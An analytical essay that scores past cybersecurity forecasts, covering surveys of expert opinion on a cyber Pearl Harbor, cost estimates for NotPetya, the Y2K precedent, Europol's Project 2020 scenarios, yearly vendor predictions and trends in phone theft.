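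In The Guardian's article, Robert Andrews, a member of Congress, allowed more time, predicting a "significant cyberattack within the next five years" on the emergency phone system, the power grid, the banks or air traffic control, unless the United States found a way to make them more secure. There is no public record of a deliberate attack that crippled any of these in America by April 2008. The forecast was therefore wrong unless security had improved enough to void it, and Andrews offered no test of that. He also needed to define "significant", because Slammer had already knocked out thousands of cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle three months before he spoke.

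### What the experts were asked

In autumn 2004 the Pew Internet Project and Elon University asked 1,286 technology specialists and interested members of the public whether they agreed that, within ten years, the country's power grid or its "networked information infrastructure" would suffer at least one "devastating" attack. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reported that 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the wording and 16% didn't answer. The trade press took this as a forecast of the "fabled electronic pearl harbor", in the words of iTnews' *The terrorists are coming... In ten years!*.

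The survey never defined "devastating", and respondents read it in incompatible ways. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security specialist, wrote that a devastating attack already happened every six to twelve months, and asked whether the question meant loss of life. The science writer Fred Hapgood thought the internet too decentralised to go down for 24 hours. On Garfinkel's first reading, the prediction was bound to come true within a year, but if it meant a day without the internet or a blackout across much of the country, it had failed by autumn 2014. The 66% who agreed with the prediction were agreeing to different statements, so their forecasts can't be given a single score.

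Pew and Elon tried again with a better question in the winter of 2013–14, and Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) reported the results. The question was whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would "have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself". Widespread harm meant either significant loss of life or losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

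That 61% is easily mistaken for a 61% probability. Someone who thinks an event slightly more likely than not will answer yes, and so will someone who is certain of it. If all 1,642 had privately put the chance at 55%, all of them should have said yes, and the headline would have been 100%. The survey therefore puts only loose limits on the average belief. Suppose everyone who said yes gave a probability between 50% and 100%, and everyone who said no gave one between 0% and 50%. Then:

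- the lowest possible average is 0.61 × 50% + 0.39 × 0%, or about 31%;
- the highest is 0.61 × 100% + 0.39 × 50%, or about 81%.

Scoring these forecasts assumes that people answered the question as written, and some of their comments suggest they didn't. Dave Kissoondoyal, a chief executive, answered yes but said, "I would not say that a major cyber attack will have caused widespread harm". Jason Pontin, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, also appears among the yes answers. He described Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a Pearl Harbor that had already happened, "although not at your defined level". Both appear to have answered a different question, whether the danger was serious.

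The respondents were also self-selected. Pew Research Center (2014) invited more than 12,000 people, of whom fewer than one in seven answered this question, and it cautioned that the results represented only those who responded. People who worry about cyber attacks may be more likely to spend time writing about them. To get a probability from a survey, researchers have to ask each person for one and then average the answers.

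### Scoring the 2014 question against NotPetya

NotPetya is the best candidate for an attack that fulfilled these forecasts. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released this destructive program through updates to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to the networks of multinational companies. Its ransom demand was a cover, and the attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a database run by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. The program also knocked out the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and had to replace thousands of computers, according to E&E News' *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*. In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware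 was Russian military operation* (2018) reported.

Estimates of the total cost differ more than tenfold. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck repeated an early figure of $850 million. When the White House blamed Russia, the Washington Free Beacon's *White House* put the cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion. The usual figure today is $10 billion, which also came from the White House. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) considers it the most credible public estimate, but notes that it became standard partly because popular media kept repeating it. Johansmeyer had once told an insurance workshop, in an offhand remark, that the cost was $8 billion.

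The companies' own accounts rule out the low figures. The drug maker Merck alone put its damage at about $870 million, and six of the largest corporate victims together reported nearly $2.3 billion. But these accounts don't confirm the $10 billion figure, because victims outside those six would have to make up more than three-quarters of it.

The security firm ESET said that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, but it was probably counting infected computers rather than money. If it meant money, the rest of the world would have lost only $2 billion of the $10 billion, which is less than the total that six foreign companies reported in those accounts. Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its national output, in a year when its economy grew. The distinction matters because the survey asked about harm to "a nation", and NotPetya's cost was spread over many.

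The verdict on the 2014 question depends on how one reads it:

| Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One attack costing at least $20 billion, since "tens" is plural | NotPetya, at about $10 billion | No |
| One attack costing at least $10 billion worldwide | NotPetya, at $10 billion or $8 billion | Yes on the first figure, no on the second |
| One attack that badly weakened a nation's ability to defend itself | None known | No |
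| All attacks on one country in a year | US losses of $57–109 billion in 2016 | Yes |

The last row uses an estimate by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers that covers everything from stolen business secrets to websites flooded with traffic. That range fits poorly with a question about "a major cyber attack", but some respondents read the question in a similarly broad way. Christian Huitema, a Microsoft engineer quoted in Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers*, wrote that thieves were already taking trade secrets "well worth tens of billions of dollars". If a long campaign of theft counts as one attack, the answer to the question was already yes before the survey began.

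The fairest verdict is that no such attack happened. The question was mainly about harm to a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself, and the dollar threshold set how much harm would count. No attack through 2025 is known to have done such harm to any country. Misreading the survey as a 61% forecast would give a score of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Under the $10 billion reading, the score would be 0.15, so whether the forecast does better than 50% depends on which loss estimate is used.

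The dollar threshold was also a poor measure of catastrophe. Verisk estimates that Sobig cost $37 billion and Mydoom, a 2004 email worm, cost $38 billion. On those figures, two attacks had passed the threshold a decade before the survey, and neither weakened any country's defences. Either the estimates are far too high, or nations can absorb a loss of tens of billions when it is spread thinly over the world's offices, or both. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates for 24 large events, many of them in popular lists of the worst viruses. Ten of the events had only one estimate or several identical ones. By these estimates, nine of the 24 events cost at least as much as NotPetya, so calling NotPetya the "most costly in history" is also doubtful. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, using an earlier list of 21 events, put NotPetya at $11.9 billion after inflation, below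 the average.

The answer to the survey's question would also be yes if an attack had caused significant loss of life. In 2020, James Lewis wrote in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that "No one has ever died from a cyberattack." A London hospital trust has since found that a 2024 attack on a blood-testing company contributed to a patient's death, but one death is far less than the survey described.

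### What the forecasters left out

Most of the harm came from many smaller crimes, not the one enormous attack that forecasters watched for. Healey found that large-scale spying by states and "overwhelming cyber crime" dominated the decade after 2001. For 2025, Americans filed a million complaints with the FBI, reporting losses of $20.9 billion, about twice the White House figure for the damage from NotPetya.

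There were early signs that theft and spying would become the main problem. Lawson notes that foreign espionage was the main worry about computers in the 1980s, before attention moved to infrastructure in the 1990s. The Dartmouth paper mentioned an FBI warning that organised crime had made inroads online. It also described Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins from 1998 onwards in which intruders, possibly Russian, took large amounts of technical defence research from American networks. Vatis's team used both as evidence that attackers were becoming more skilled and might disrupt infrastructure, but did not forecast that theft and spying would become the larger problem. In 2003 the security specialist Bruce Schneier came closer, telling The Guardian that crime was "our biggest problem".

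The 2004 survey asked experts about 14 predictions, on subjects from home-schooling to online voting. None was about fraud, extortion or espionage, so scoring them would show nothing about the crimes that grew most. Ten years later, some respondents did raise these crimes. Lee McKnight, a professor at Syracuse University, pointed out that the extortionists behind CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program, had just made $100 million in 60 days.

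Forecasters of catastrophe would have done better to ask what each kind of offender wanted than to assume that somebody would want to break whatever was vulnerable. Thieves need the banks and the internet to keep working, and Lewis argues that the most skilled criminals avoid catastrophic attacks because there is almost no money in them. Spies want to remain unnoticed. According to the Cato Institute, Chinese hackers copied the plans of the F-35 fighter. Shutting down the networks they were reading would have ended their access. Terrorists did want destruction, but Schneier argued that they "are out to cause fear, not inconvenience," and doubted that losing the internet would frighten anyone.

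The mistake may have done harm. Lawson and Middleton report that since 2016 many have argued that the fixation on a cyber Pearl Harbor left the United States watching for the wrong kind of attack when Russian hackers interfered in that year's presidential election.

### Did the warnings prevent the attack?

In the case of the Iraq war, the predicted harm more likely failed to occur because few people tried to cause it than because people heeded the warnings and spent money on security. Those who gave the warnings can argue for the second explanation, which the Guardian raised in 2003 because many companies had strengthened their defences before the war. But better defences should make attacks fail, and would not by themselves stop people from trying. Attempts against military computers hadn't risen significantly, and a spokesman for the military's network defenders said they had needed to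 do "very little" to prepare.

Fear of retaliation could explain a lack of attempts by states, and Lewis thinks it is a large part of the reason. But this is a different defence of the warnings, because it relies more on American military power than on computer security.

The year 2000 bug is the best-known test of the argument that precautions prevented a disaster. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Forecasters warned of failing power grids, banks and aircraft, but very little went wrong when the date came. The US Commerce Department had estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs.

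The Y2K repairs clearly did some good. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch an unrepaired program fail. Nobody has such direct evidence for an attack that never came. A few faults also got through. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and a faulty repair left the United States without the use of some spy satellites for several days.

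The evidence on whether the repairs prevented a catastrophe comes from countries that did less. Italy and South Korea started late. American officials were so worried about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova that they offered embassy staff there the chance to leave. None of these countries suffered a serious breakdown. The comparison is imperfect because they depended less on computers, used some of the same software that Western suppliers had already fixed, and could repair things as they broke. Still, if the direst forecasts had been right, at least one of the poorly prepared countries should have had a disaster. The repairs probably prevented many errors, but the forecasts of collapse would probably have been wrong even if the world had done much less.

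Warnings of an electronic Pearl Harbor are harder to defend than warnings about the Y2K bug. The bug had a known cause and a fixed date, after which people could compare those who had prepared with those who hadn't. Without a known cause or date for an attack, forecasters can always credit precautions for another quiet year or postpone the predicted date. Lewis describes more than a decade of yearly predictions that terrorists and other non-state groups would have the most destructive tools in two or three years.

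### "Cyber-doom" and the evidence on collapse

Lawson calls these forecasts "cyber-doom scenarios", hypothetical stories in which an attack destroys vital systems, causing the economy or even civilisation to collapse. In one from 2010, by the former White House official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, an attack wrecks or disrupts all of America's infrastructure in 15 minutes and kills thousands. Besides criticising the forecasts for failing to come true, Lawson asks whether collapse would follow even if hackers could do such damage to infrastructure.

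History suggests that a cyber attack wouldn't paralyse a society. In the 1920s, military theorists in Britain and America argued that industrial societies were so interconnected that bombing would paralyse them almost at once, but the bombing in the Second World War did not bring quick victories. Lewis makes the same comparison, citing the American survey of the bombing's effects, which found that resistance hardened and factories resumed production. Lawson sees the fear of cyber attack as the latest form of an old fear of technology out of control. A century ago, people worried that "wire devils" would use the telegraph to crash the American economy.

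Lawson wrote in 2011, so later attacks can test the argument. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In February 2022, as Russia invaded, its hackers disabled satellite internet service that Ukraine's military used, but Ukraine kept fighting. Lawson's view fits these cases better than the catastrophic scenarios do. But all three were attacks by one state on one country, and none was a sustained attempt to keep the power off for weeks in winter. The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the chance were 2% a year, there would still be about a 50% chance of going 35 years without one.

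Lawson also objects that doom scenarios lead to bad policy, because they favour military control and centralisation over systems that can fail in part and recover quickly. People who promote these scenarios don't always believe them. Lewis recalls that someone who wrote one of the first reports to warn of a cyber Pearl Harbor was later asked why, when it was clear that none was coming, and explained that the aim had been to scare people into action. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), two researchers who had studied the phrase called such framing "a dangerous distraction". Forecasters should treat such warnings in old reports as evidence of what the writers wanted done, and look elsewhere for estimates of how likely an attack was.

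## Scoring scenario studies and yearly vendor predictions

Police, universities and security firms have also written more careful scenarios than the cyber-doom stories, and a few later checked how accurate theirs were. The best-known case is Project 2020. Europol, the European Union's police agency, led it for the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA), a non-profit group that supported police cyber crime units. The study began in 2012 and its white paper came out in September 2013, according to ABI Research's *Project 2020* (2013).

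Trend Micro, a security firm, summarised the threats the industry was reporting in 2012. Europol staff then searched scientific abstracts and other public material for emerging technologies, and held two workshops with outsiders. They mapped how the technologies depended on each other, looked for openings criminals could use, and turned the results into three stories about 2020. In one, a 23-year-old called Kinuko sees adverts and friends' locations through her contact lenses, and hears that gamers with implants are catching malware. In another, thieves reroute a manufacturer's automated deliveries. The third is about a fictional country where an attack on a city's traffic system causes fatal crashes. A panel of experts reviewed the draft.

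ICSPA's *Project 2020 Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime* describes its scenarios as "not predictions of a single future", and the team deliberately made some technologies spread faster in them than seemed likely. But the white paper also lists 17 kinds of criminal activity that "may be more apparent" in 2020, and those can be checked against what happened.

Victoria Baines, who led the work at Europol, and Rik Ferguson of Trend Micro checked the forecasts themselves in a 2020 review, *The Benefit of Foresight*. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, reports that they found 84% of the anticipated crimes had appeared. Baines described a loose test in SC Media's *From a tech explosion to accidental cyberattacks* (2021), where she said the overwhelming majority of the threats "were present in some form, at least, by 2020".

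The hit rate depends heavily on the test used. The same review covered 19 predictions about technology, and Dark Reading's *Automation & Pervasive, Connected Technology to Pose Cyber Threats in 2030* (2021) gives two scores for them. Nine of the 19 technologies (47%) had become mainstream by 2020, while 17 of the predictions (89%) had come true "to some extent".

### Sorting the expected crimes

The list of crimes can be sorted in a similar way. Here a crime "happened" if offenders were committing it repeatedly by the end of 2020, and happened "in part" if there were only isolated cases or a weaker version. The list has 17 entries, but two of them name two crimes each, so there are 19 crimes in total.

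Eight of the 19 predictions came true. Attackers cut off power in Ukraine and flooded websites with traffic from cloud servers. Criminals traded in stolen and fake virtual goods, flew drugs into prisons by drone, and rented "bulletproof" servers, whose owners ignore complaints. They also gathered intelligence on their victims, stole the identities of chosen targets and manipulated reputations. The other 11 predictions held up less well.

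| Expected crime | What had happened by the end of 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Botnets move from devices to the cloud | Criminals hijacked cloud accounts, but Mirai, a huge botnet of 2016, ran on home cameras and routers | In part |
| Avatar hijack | Thieves took over game and social media accounts, but the study's lifelike virtual doubles were not in general use | In part |
| Cyber gang wars | Mirai deleted rival programs from the devices it infected | In part |
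| Physical attacks on data centres and internet exchanges | Arsonists burned phone masts in Britain | In part |
| Cyber-enabled violence against individuals | Someone sent a flashing image to a journalist with epilepsy, who had a seizure | In part |
| Attacks and frauds using augmented reality | Police in Missouri said robbers had used the game Pokémon Go to lure victims | In part |
| Hacks of connected devices with physical effects | An attack cut off the heating in two Finnish apartment buildings | In part |
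| Theft or faking of tiny payments | Fake clicks on adverts earned criminals fractions of a cent each | In part |
| Malware for human implants | No known criminal case | No |
| Beating biometric checks | Researchers fooled fingerprint readers, but criminals found easier ways in | No |
| A market for scramblers of mood recognition and similar technologies | No such market, though shops legally sold wallets that block contactless readers | No |

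By the strict test the hit rate is 8 out of 19, or 42%. Counting partial successes raises it to 16 out of 19, or 84%, the same figure as in the 2020 review, although Baines and Ferguson may have counted differently. Some of these verdicts are debatable. Gang wars, for instance, might deserve a "no", because Baines and Ferguson's successor study, *Project 2030*, lists cooperation between gangs among the common themes of security firms' predictions for 2020. But changing two or three verdicts would not eliminate the eight-crime difference between the strict count and the one that includes partial successes.

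The Pokémon Go robberies show how loosely a prediction can match events and still count as "present in some form." In Kinuko's world, criminals tampered with what people saw in front of them. The Pokémon Go robbers waited beside a spot marked in a phone game, which is very different but still a case of criminals misusing augmented reality.

### Why 84% flatters the study

If ICSPA's list is read as 19 flat predictions, eight were right. Six of those eight crimes were already happening when the team made the list, and only drone crime and attacks from cloud servers were really new. ICSPA also grouped the threats into seven broad categories, such as intrusion and data destruction, and acknowledged that the "vast majority" were present to some degree in 2012. Somebody who had predicted that the old crimes would continue and none of the new ones would take hold would have been right about 17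 of the 19.

Five of the entries use words like "sophisticated", "advanced" or "mature", which turn a claim like "criminals will manipulate reputations" into a prediction of change. ICSPA might therefore answer that it expected the old crimes to get worse. But it gave no measure of sophistication, so a reviewer can only ignore these words or guess what they meant.

The white paper has no probabilities either, so nobody can tell whether the team thought malware for implants as likely as identity theft.

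The worst omission was ransomware. Neither "ransomware" nor "extortion" appears in the white paper's text. The crime was already known at the time. Europol had helped Spanish police break up a ransomware gang in February 2013, and CryptoLocker appeared in the month the paper came out. In 2020, the year the study was about, criminals published data stolen in more than 1,200 ransomware attacks, according to BAE Systems' *Ransomware Report calls for urgent action after surge in attacks* (2021). Trend Micro, which had supplied the 2012 baseline, told readers in 2021 that "You can't talk about cyber threats in 2021 without talking about ransomware."

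Omitted crimes don't lower the 84%, because a hit rate covers only the crimes on the list. To find the omissions, a reviewer has to start with the crimes of 2020 and check whether the list included them. For their second study, Baines and Ferguson compiled such crimes from reports by Europol, Interpol and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They include ransomware, business email compromise and SIM swapping, in which a thief takes over a victim's phone number. The 2013 paper names none of the three, though it mentions criminals tricking employees. In the FBI figures that Moore analysed, business email compromise and investment fraud made up about half of all reported losses in 2021, and neither is among the 17 entries.

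The method helps explain these gaps. The team started from emerging technologies and asked how criminals could abuse each one, which is a good way to come up with threats such as malware for implants. But ransomware gangs combined old encryption with a new way to get paid, and email fraudsters needed little more than a convincing message. Someone searching scientific abstracts for new technology would have had little reason to notice either. When the project launched, Professional Security quoted Baines as saying that criminals "can still surprise us" and that the groups taking part could "make sure this will no longer be the case", but ransomware still came as a surprise.

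### Berkeley's scenarios for 2025

*Future Scenarios and Challenges for Security and Privacy* (2018) surveyed a group of scenario studies of this kind, including work from Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and the University of California, Berkeley. That year Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the research organisation CNA worked on a new set of scenarios for 2025, and *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) assessed the results.

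In the first of the four stories, governments lost control of quantum computers, and criminal networks obtained them. In the second, precise data about everyone removed the small uncertainties that make social life easier, so people adopted several digital identities. In the third, after catastrophic security failures, some governments handed the internet to large technology firms while others made it a tool of the state. In the fourth, insecurity nearly destroyed online business, and companies moved to a heavily monitored network guarded by AI.

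None of these came true as written. Merrill and Weber instead take credit for the broader ideas behind them, including that technology advances in sudden jumps and that governments would treat computer chips and AI as national assets. The first idea is too general to fail, because some technology will probably jump ahead in any seven-year period. The second is a reasonable hit, since the US-China dispute over chips grew after 2018.

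Merrill and Weber's review is more useful than the review of Project 2020 because it includes what the scenarios left out. They call ransomware an "ironic and unacceptable miss". They explain that the scenarios concentrated on technology, while ransomware grew through new business models in which developers rented their software to less skilled criminals. Berkeley had less excuse than Europol for missing it, since ransomware had already shut down hospitals in Britain by 2018.

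They are more forgiving about attacks through suppliers, which they put under "What we couldn't have seen". Their example is SolarWinds, an American software company whose updates Russian spies used in 2020 to enter its customers' networks. But NotPetya had spread through software updates in 2017, the year before Berkeley and CNA wrote the scenarios, so supplier attacks belong with the misses.

### Project 2030

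For their second study, published in 2021, Baines and Ferguson kept most of their earlier method and added a survey. They gave specialists 32 statements about 2030 and asked whether each was too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. They used the 101 completed surveys to adjust stories set in New San Joban, a fictional city-state where hackers lock people out of their homes and hijacked street lights call premium-rate numbers.

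The study's eight categories of crime now include extortion and influence operations, so its authors had learned from what happened after 2013. The categories will be little use for scoring, however, because they also include "unauthorised access" and "data manipulation", which almost certainly happen every year.

The survey statements at least have a date, but many would fail the clairvoyant test. One says that by 2030 "Civilians will go into space for fun", which a paying tourist had already done in 2001. Another says that "Some people will suffer technological unemployment", which has been happening since at least the introduction of the power loom. A third, which 63% agreed with, says that most of cybersecurity will be AI systems attacking and defending, and that zero-day flaws will be a daily event. It combines two claims, so someone who believed only one of them had no way to answer.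 As with the Pew survey of 2014, the 63% is a share of respondents, not a probability.

Some statements could be scored after small changes. For example, "Vehicles with Level 4 autonomy will be widespread", which refers to cars that drive themselves within a set area, needs only a minimum number of cities and a source for the count. Adding these details now, before anyone knows the answers, would make the 2030 review much more informative than the 2020 one.

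### Yearly lists from security firms

Every December, security firms publish predictions for the next year. In the yearly round-up *Top Cyber Security Industry Predictions for 2020*, Lohrmann (2019) reported receiving hundreds of emails and thousands of predictions. With so many predictions, at least one will match almost anything that happens.

The Parallax's *How cybersecurity forecasts got 2018 wrong* groups the failed forecasts by cause. The reporter attributed the absence of some predicted harms to luck. Symantec had expected criminals to hold expensive home devices to ransom, Trend Micro had expected "biohacking" through wearables and medical devices, and the technology chief of the security firm Webroot had written that a cyber attack would injure or kill people that year. No such cases made the news. Other forecasters expected too much of governments, and some focused on the wrong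 threats, with several firms expecting a terrible year for Android malware.

"We got lucky" is a doubtful verdict, because a year without the predicted attacks is equally consistent with an exaggerated forecast, and luck becomes the less likely explanation after many such years. Project 2020 had included malware for humans five years earlier, and Computerworld's *Hocus-pocus! The stupidity of cybersecurity predictions* (2016) noted that people had considered fatal hacks of medical devices possible for more than a decade without a real case.

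Some of the other predictions failed because of timing. Experian predicted that American companies would face large fines in 2018 under the EU's new data protection law. None did that year, but in January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million. Although the prediction was wrong for 2018, it would have been useful to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance.

A forecaster can also exploit timing by repeating a prediction until it comes true. The Computerworld columnist suspected that firms did this because nobody remembers the failures. Suppose a certain crime has a 5% chance of happening each year. A firm that predicts it for ten years running has about a 40% chance of being right at least once, and can then advertise that success. If the firm gave a probability of 90% every year and the crime happened in one of those years, its Brier score would be 0.73, while a forecaster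 who said 5% every year would score 0.09.

Other predictions can't fail, such as Trend Micro's for 2020 that extortion and phishing "will remain, but new risks will inevitably emerge". The Computerworld columnist advised readers to find last year's list before reading this year's, and complained that firms often predicted things that had already happened, such as attacks on power grids.

Yearly lists of predictions can contain good forecasts. LogRhythm, a security firm that reviewed its old lists "to see what we got right", had predicted that 2018 would bring a data breach settlement larger than the record $115 million Anthem had agreed to pay. In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million over a breach it had concealed. The prediction came true if Uber's settlement, which was with state governments, can be compared with Anthem's, which was with customers.

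### Forecasters who grade themselves

In *Reflections On 2020*, the research firm Forrester graded five of its predictions for 2020 on a scale from A ("We were right and we have proof") to F. It gave one A, two Bs, a C and a D. The A was for the prediction that a local government would seek disaster relief for ransomware damage. As proof, Forrester cited states that had budgeted for helping private businesses after attacks and states that had trained police and the National Guard to respond, but neither is an example of a local government seeking disaster relief.

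The other grades are also generous. Forrester predicted 15% growth in anti-surveillance technology and gave itself a B for being "likely too conservative", without citing a growth figure. A prediction that deepfake fraud would cost businesses more than $250 million got a D, the grade for being too early, though the analysts admitted they could hardly tell whether it was right. On the evidence they offered, none of the five predictions had clearly come true. The analysts deserve credit for publishing the grades and for putting numbers in three of the predictions, which lets others check them.

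Fortalice's *Predicting the Future of Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a system that leaves even more room for lenient grading. Staff at the consultancy graded predictions by their own chief executive, Theresa Payton, on a scale of one to five "crystal balls". Each grade combined accuracy, impact and relevance in the predicted year "or surrounding years". If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any one year, also counting the year before and the year after raises the chance of a hit to 49%. Because a single grade covers both accuracy and impact, readers also can't tell a correct prediction about something small from a wrong one about something large.

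In SecurityWeek's *Revisited After a Decade*, a columnist returned to three optimistic predictions for 2011: organisations would recognise the threat from skilled, persistent attackers, police would get better at catching criminals, and becoming a fraudster would get harder. The third failed within a year, when automated shops began selling stolen card details around the clock. Ten years later, the columnist found some comfort even in that prediction, because police had closed many criminal forums and chips had made American cards harder to copy.

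The evidence for the other two mostly shows effort. Security budgets and staff training had grown, and there were notable arrests every year, but neither shows whether organisations suffered fewer break-ins or whether a given criminal was more likely to be caught. The columnist also declared that hacktivism, or hacking as political protest, was "no longer an issue". It returned on a large scale in 2022, when volunteers on both sides joined in after Russia invaded Ukraine.

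Bruce Schneier's record is harder to fault, partly because his claim was more modest. In a 2010 column for Dark Reading, he argued that cryptography could do little about the main security problems of the day, such as identity theft, worms and attacks that flood websites. He had been making that argument since 2000, and it still held in 2020, when ransomware gangs were using cryptography against their victims. The argument was about what a tool can't do, so no new crime was likely to overturn it. However, Schneier picked the column when Dark Reading asked five contributors to choose their favourite pieces, so it is not a random sample of his work (Schneier, 2026, *Cyber Pioneers Ponder Past as Prologue*).

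Security researchers can make forecasts that outsiders can score without relying on the forecasters' own judgment. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), which covers software flaws rather than crimes, ends with a forecast of how many flaws the US government's public database would list over the following year, with a range for each date and instructions for checking the count. The researchers even suggested that readers could try to prove them wrong by finding more flaws.

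### Who gains from a frightening forecast

Security firms use their forecasts to sell protection. On its Project 2030 website, Trend Micro cites the accuracy of Project 2020 as a sign that "it is possible to anticipate the evolution of cybercrime". The page then promotes the company's "proven foresight" and its security platform. The team had said its scenarios weren't predictions, which protects them from being counted as wrong, but the company still takes credit for their accuracy. Trend Micro's press release *A Glimpse into the Future* (2021) calls the study "not a definitive vision of what will be" and then lists its "predictions".

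The press has its own reasons to publish yearly predictions. Columnists need material in late December, when there is little news, and the Computerworld columnist describes publicists pressing executives for predictions and offering them to any outlet that will take them. Headlines then drop any caution in the original. Infosecurity Magazine presented the Kinuko scenario under the headline *In 2020, Cyberthreats Get Physical*, with no "might" or "could".

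Public bodies can also gain from predicting more crime. Project 2020 said that the police would need their capacities "significantly enhanced" to cope with crime in 2020, and a police agency led the study. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and the police probably did need more specialists. But an agency may be blamed if crime rises more than it predicted, and it may get a larger budget if it predicts too much.

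The criminologist David Wall argued in *Cybercrime and the Culture of Fear* (2008) that the idea of cyber crime came partly from science fiction, and that reporting of dystopian stories about networked life heightens public fear. This fear then shapes what people expect to happen to them online and what laws they want, which helps keep myths about cyber crime alive. Baines has similarly complained of "dystopian technophobia" in the general media.

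Baines and Ferguson used fiction to publicize their findings, and Trend Micro turned both studies into drama series. In SC Media's *Must see TV*, Ferguson recalled holding back some ideas because they served only "the scare factor", but added that a video needs "a big bang" and a cliffhanger. An audience is more likely to remember a brain implant infected with malware than an accounts clerk paying a false invoice, even though invoice fraud is far more common.

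Incentives to exaggerate may account for the many alarming predictions that failed, but they don't explain every error. Project 2020 left out ransomware, even though security firms had as much to gain from warning about it as about hacked implants. Merrill and Weber's explanation, that forecasters focused too much on technology and too little on how criminals make money, fits the omissions better.

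### Testing whether scenarios prepare people

People who write scenarios say their stories help readers prepare, whether or not they come true. Baines told M3AAWG's members that "there is no excuse for failing to prepare". Project 2020 offers some support for this view. A company that heeded the study's warnings about data destruction might have kept backups away from its main network, and would then have recovered faster from ransomware, which the study never mentioned. But the backups would not have stopped a gang from publishing stolen files.

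But the claim that a scenario prepares people is also a prediction, and evidence can count against it. Most reviews have measured whether the scenarios reached an audience. Trend Micro's *Future Imperfect* judges the Project 2020 series a success because it got into the mainstream press and won awards. The British government's Foresight programme went further in reviewing its 2004 study of online trust and crime. *Cyber trust and crime prevention* (2006) reviewed the results after a year, and the *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention Mid-Term Review*, which ran to January 2009, examined the study's impact on government departments, academia and business, and what had limited it. Reviews like these can show whether people used the study, but to show that it left them better prepared, a reviewer would also need to know what similar organisations did without it.

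An experiment could supply that comparison. Researchers would recruit, say, 200 organisations and choose half at random to spend a day on scenarios. The rest would spend the day on a list of the previous year's costliest crimes, because any day spent thinking about security may help. Six months later the researchers would check specific actions, such as whether each organisation had tested restoring its files from a backup. They would then simulate a kind of attack that was in neither the scenarios nor the list, and time the recovery.

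Real attacks would be too rare for a reliable comparison. If 5% of the organisations suffered a serious one each year, there would be about ten cases to compare, and one very large loss could determine the result. The simulation avoids this problem and tests the strongest claim for scenarios, that practising with imagined futures helps people handle one that nobody imagined. If the scenario group recovered no faster, organisations would do better to spend the day on last year's crimes, which are easier to study and, judging by Project 2020's record, likely to continue.

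## Scoring the forecasts of mobile phone crime

Predictions about mobile phone crime are easier to check than most, because interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales have asked about stolen phones since 2005, and researchers have measured malware infections on phones since the early 2010s. Criminologists were broadly right about theft, but security firms were wrong about malware for years. Neither group paid much attention to the frauds that now cost phone users far more than malware does.

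### Phone theft and the crime harvest

Ken Pease, a British criminologist, used the term "crime harvest" for a pattern that follows the release of a desirable new product. The maker gives little thought to theft, thieves notice, and thefts rise. Victims, police and politicians then press the maker until it adds security, and thefts fall. Cars are the standard example. Car theft rose quickly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, recounts that manufacturers often acted only after a published ranking of the most-stolen models or a new law. Car theft then fell by around three-quarters in many rich countries.

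The pattern implies that thefts of an insecure product will fall once its maker secures it, but not how soon, and with phones the wait was long. Phone theft began to rise rapidly in the mid-1990s. Every handset has a 15-digit serial number, and the main remedy was a blacklist that let networks refuse to connect handsets their owners had reported stolen. A database for sharing these lists between countries has existed since 1996, but by 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to it. Thieves could also change the serial number with software or sell the phone abroad. Farrell suspected that the industry had little reason to fix these weaknesses, because victims buy new phones and networks earn money from both the stolen phone and its replacement. Phone companies had acted much faster against "cloned" phones, which let criminals make calls at the companies' expense.

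In September 2013 Apple added Activation Lock, which lets an owner disable a stolen iPhone remotely. Over the next 12 months iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015). Robberies of all phones fell less, by 27% and 16%, according to *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*, which compares slightly longer periods. Some thieves had changed targets, and WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung phones, which had no such lock yet, rose.

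That switch is also the best evidence that the lock worked, because a general decline in street crime would have reduced thefts of both makes. The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) found that iPhone thefts and the black-market price of stolen iPhones both fell in London after Apple introduced the lock. Samsung then added its own lock, and reported phone theft in London fell by about another 20% in 2015, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a research group that analysed the police data.

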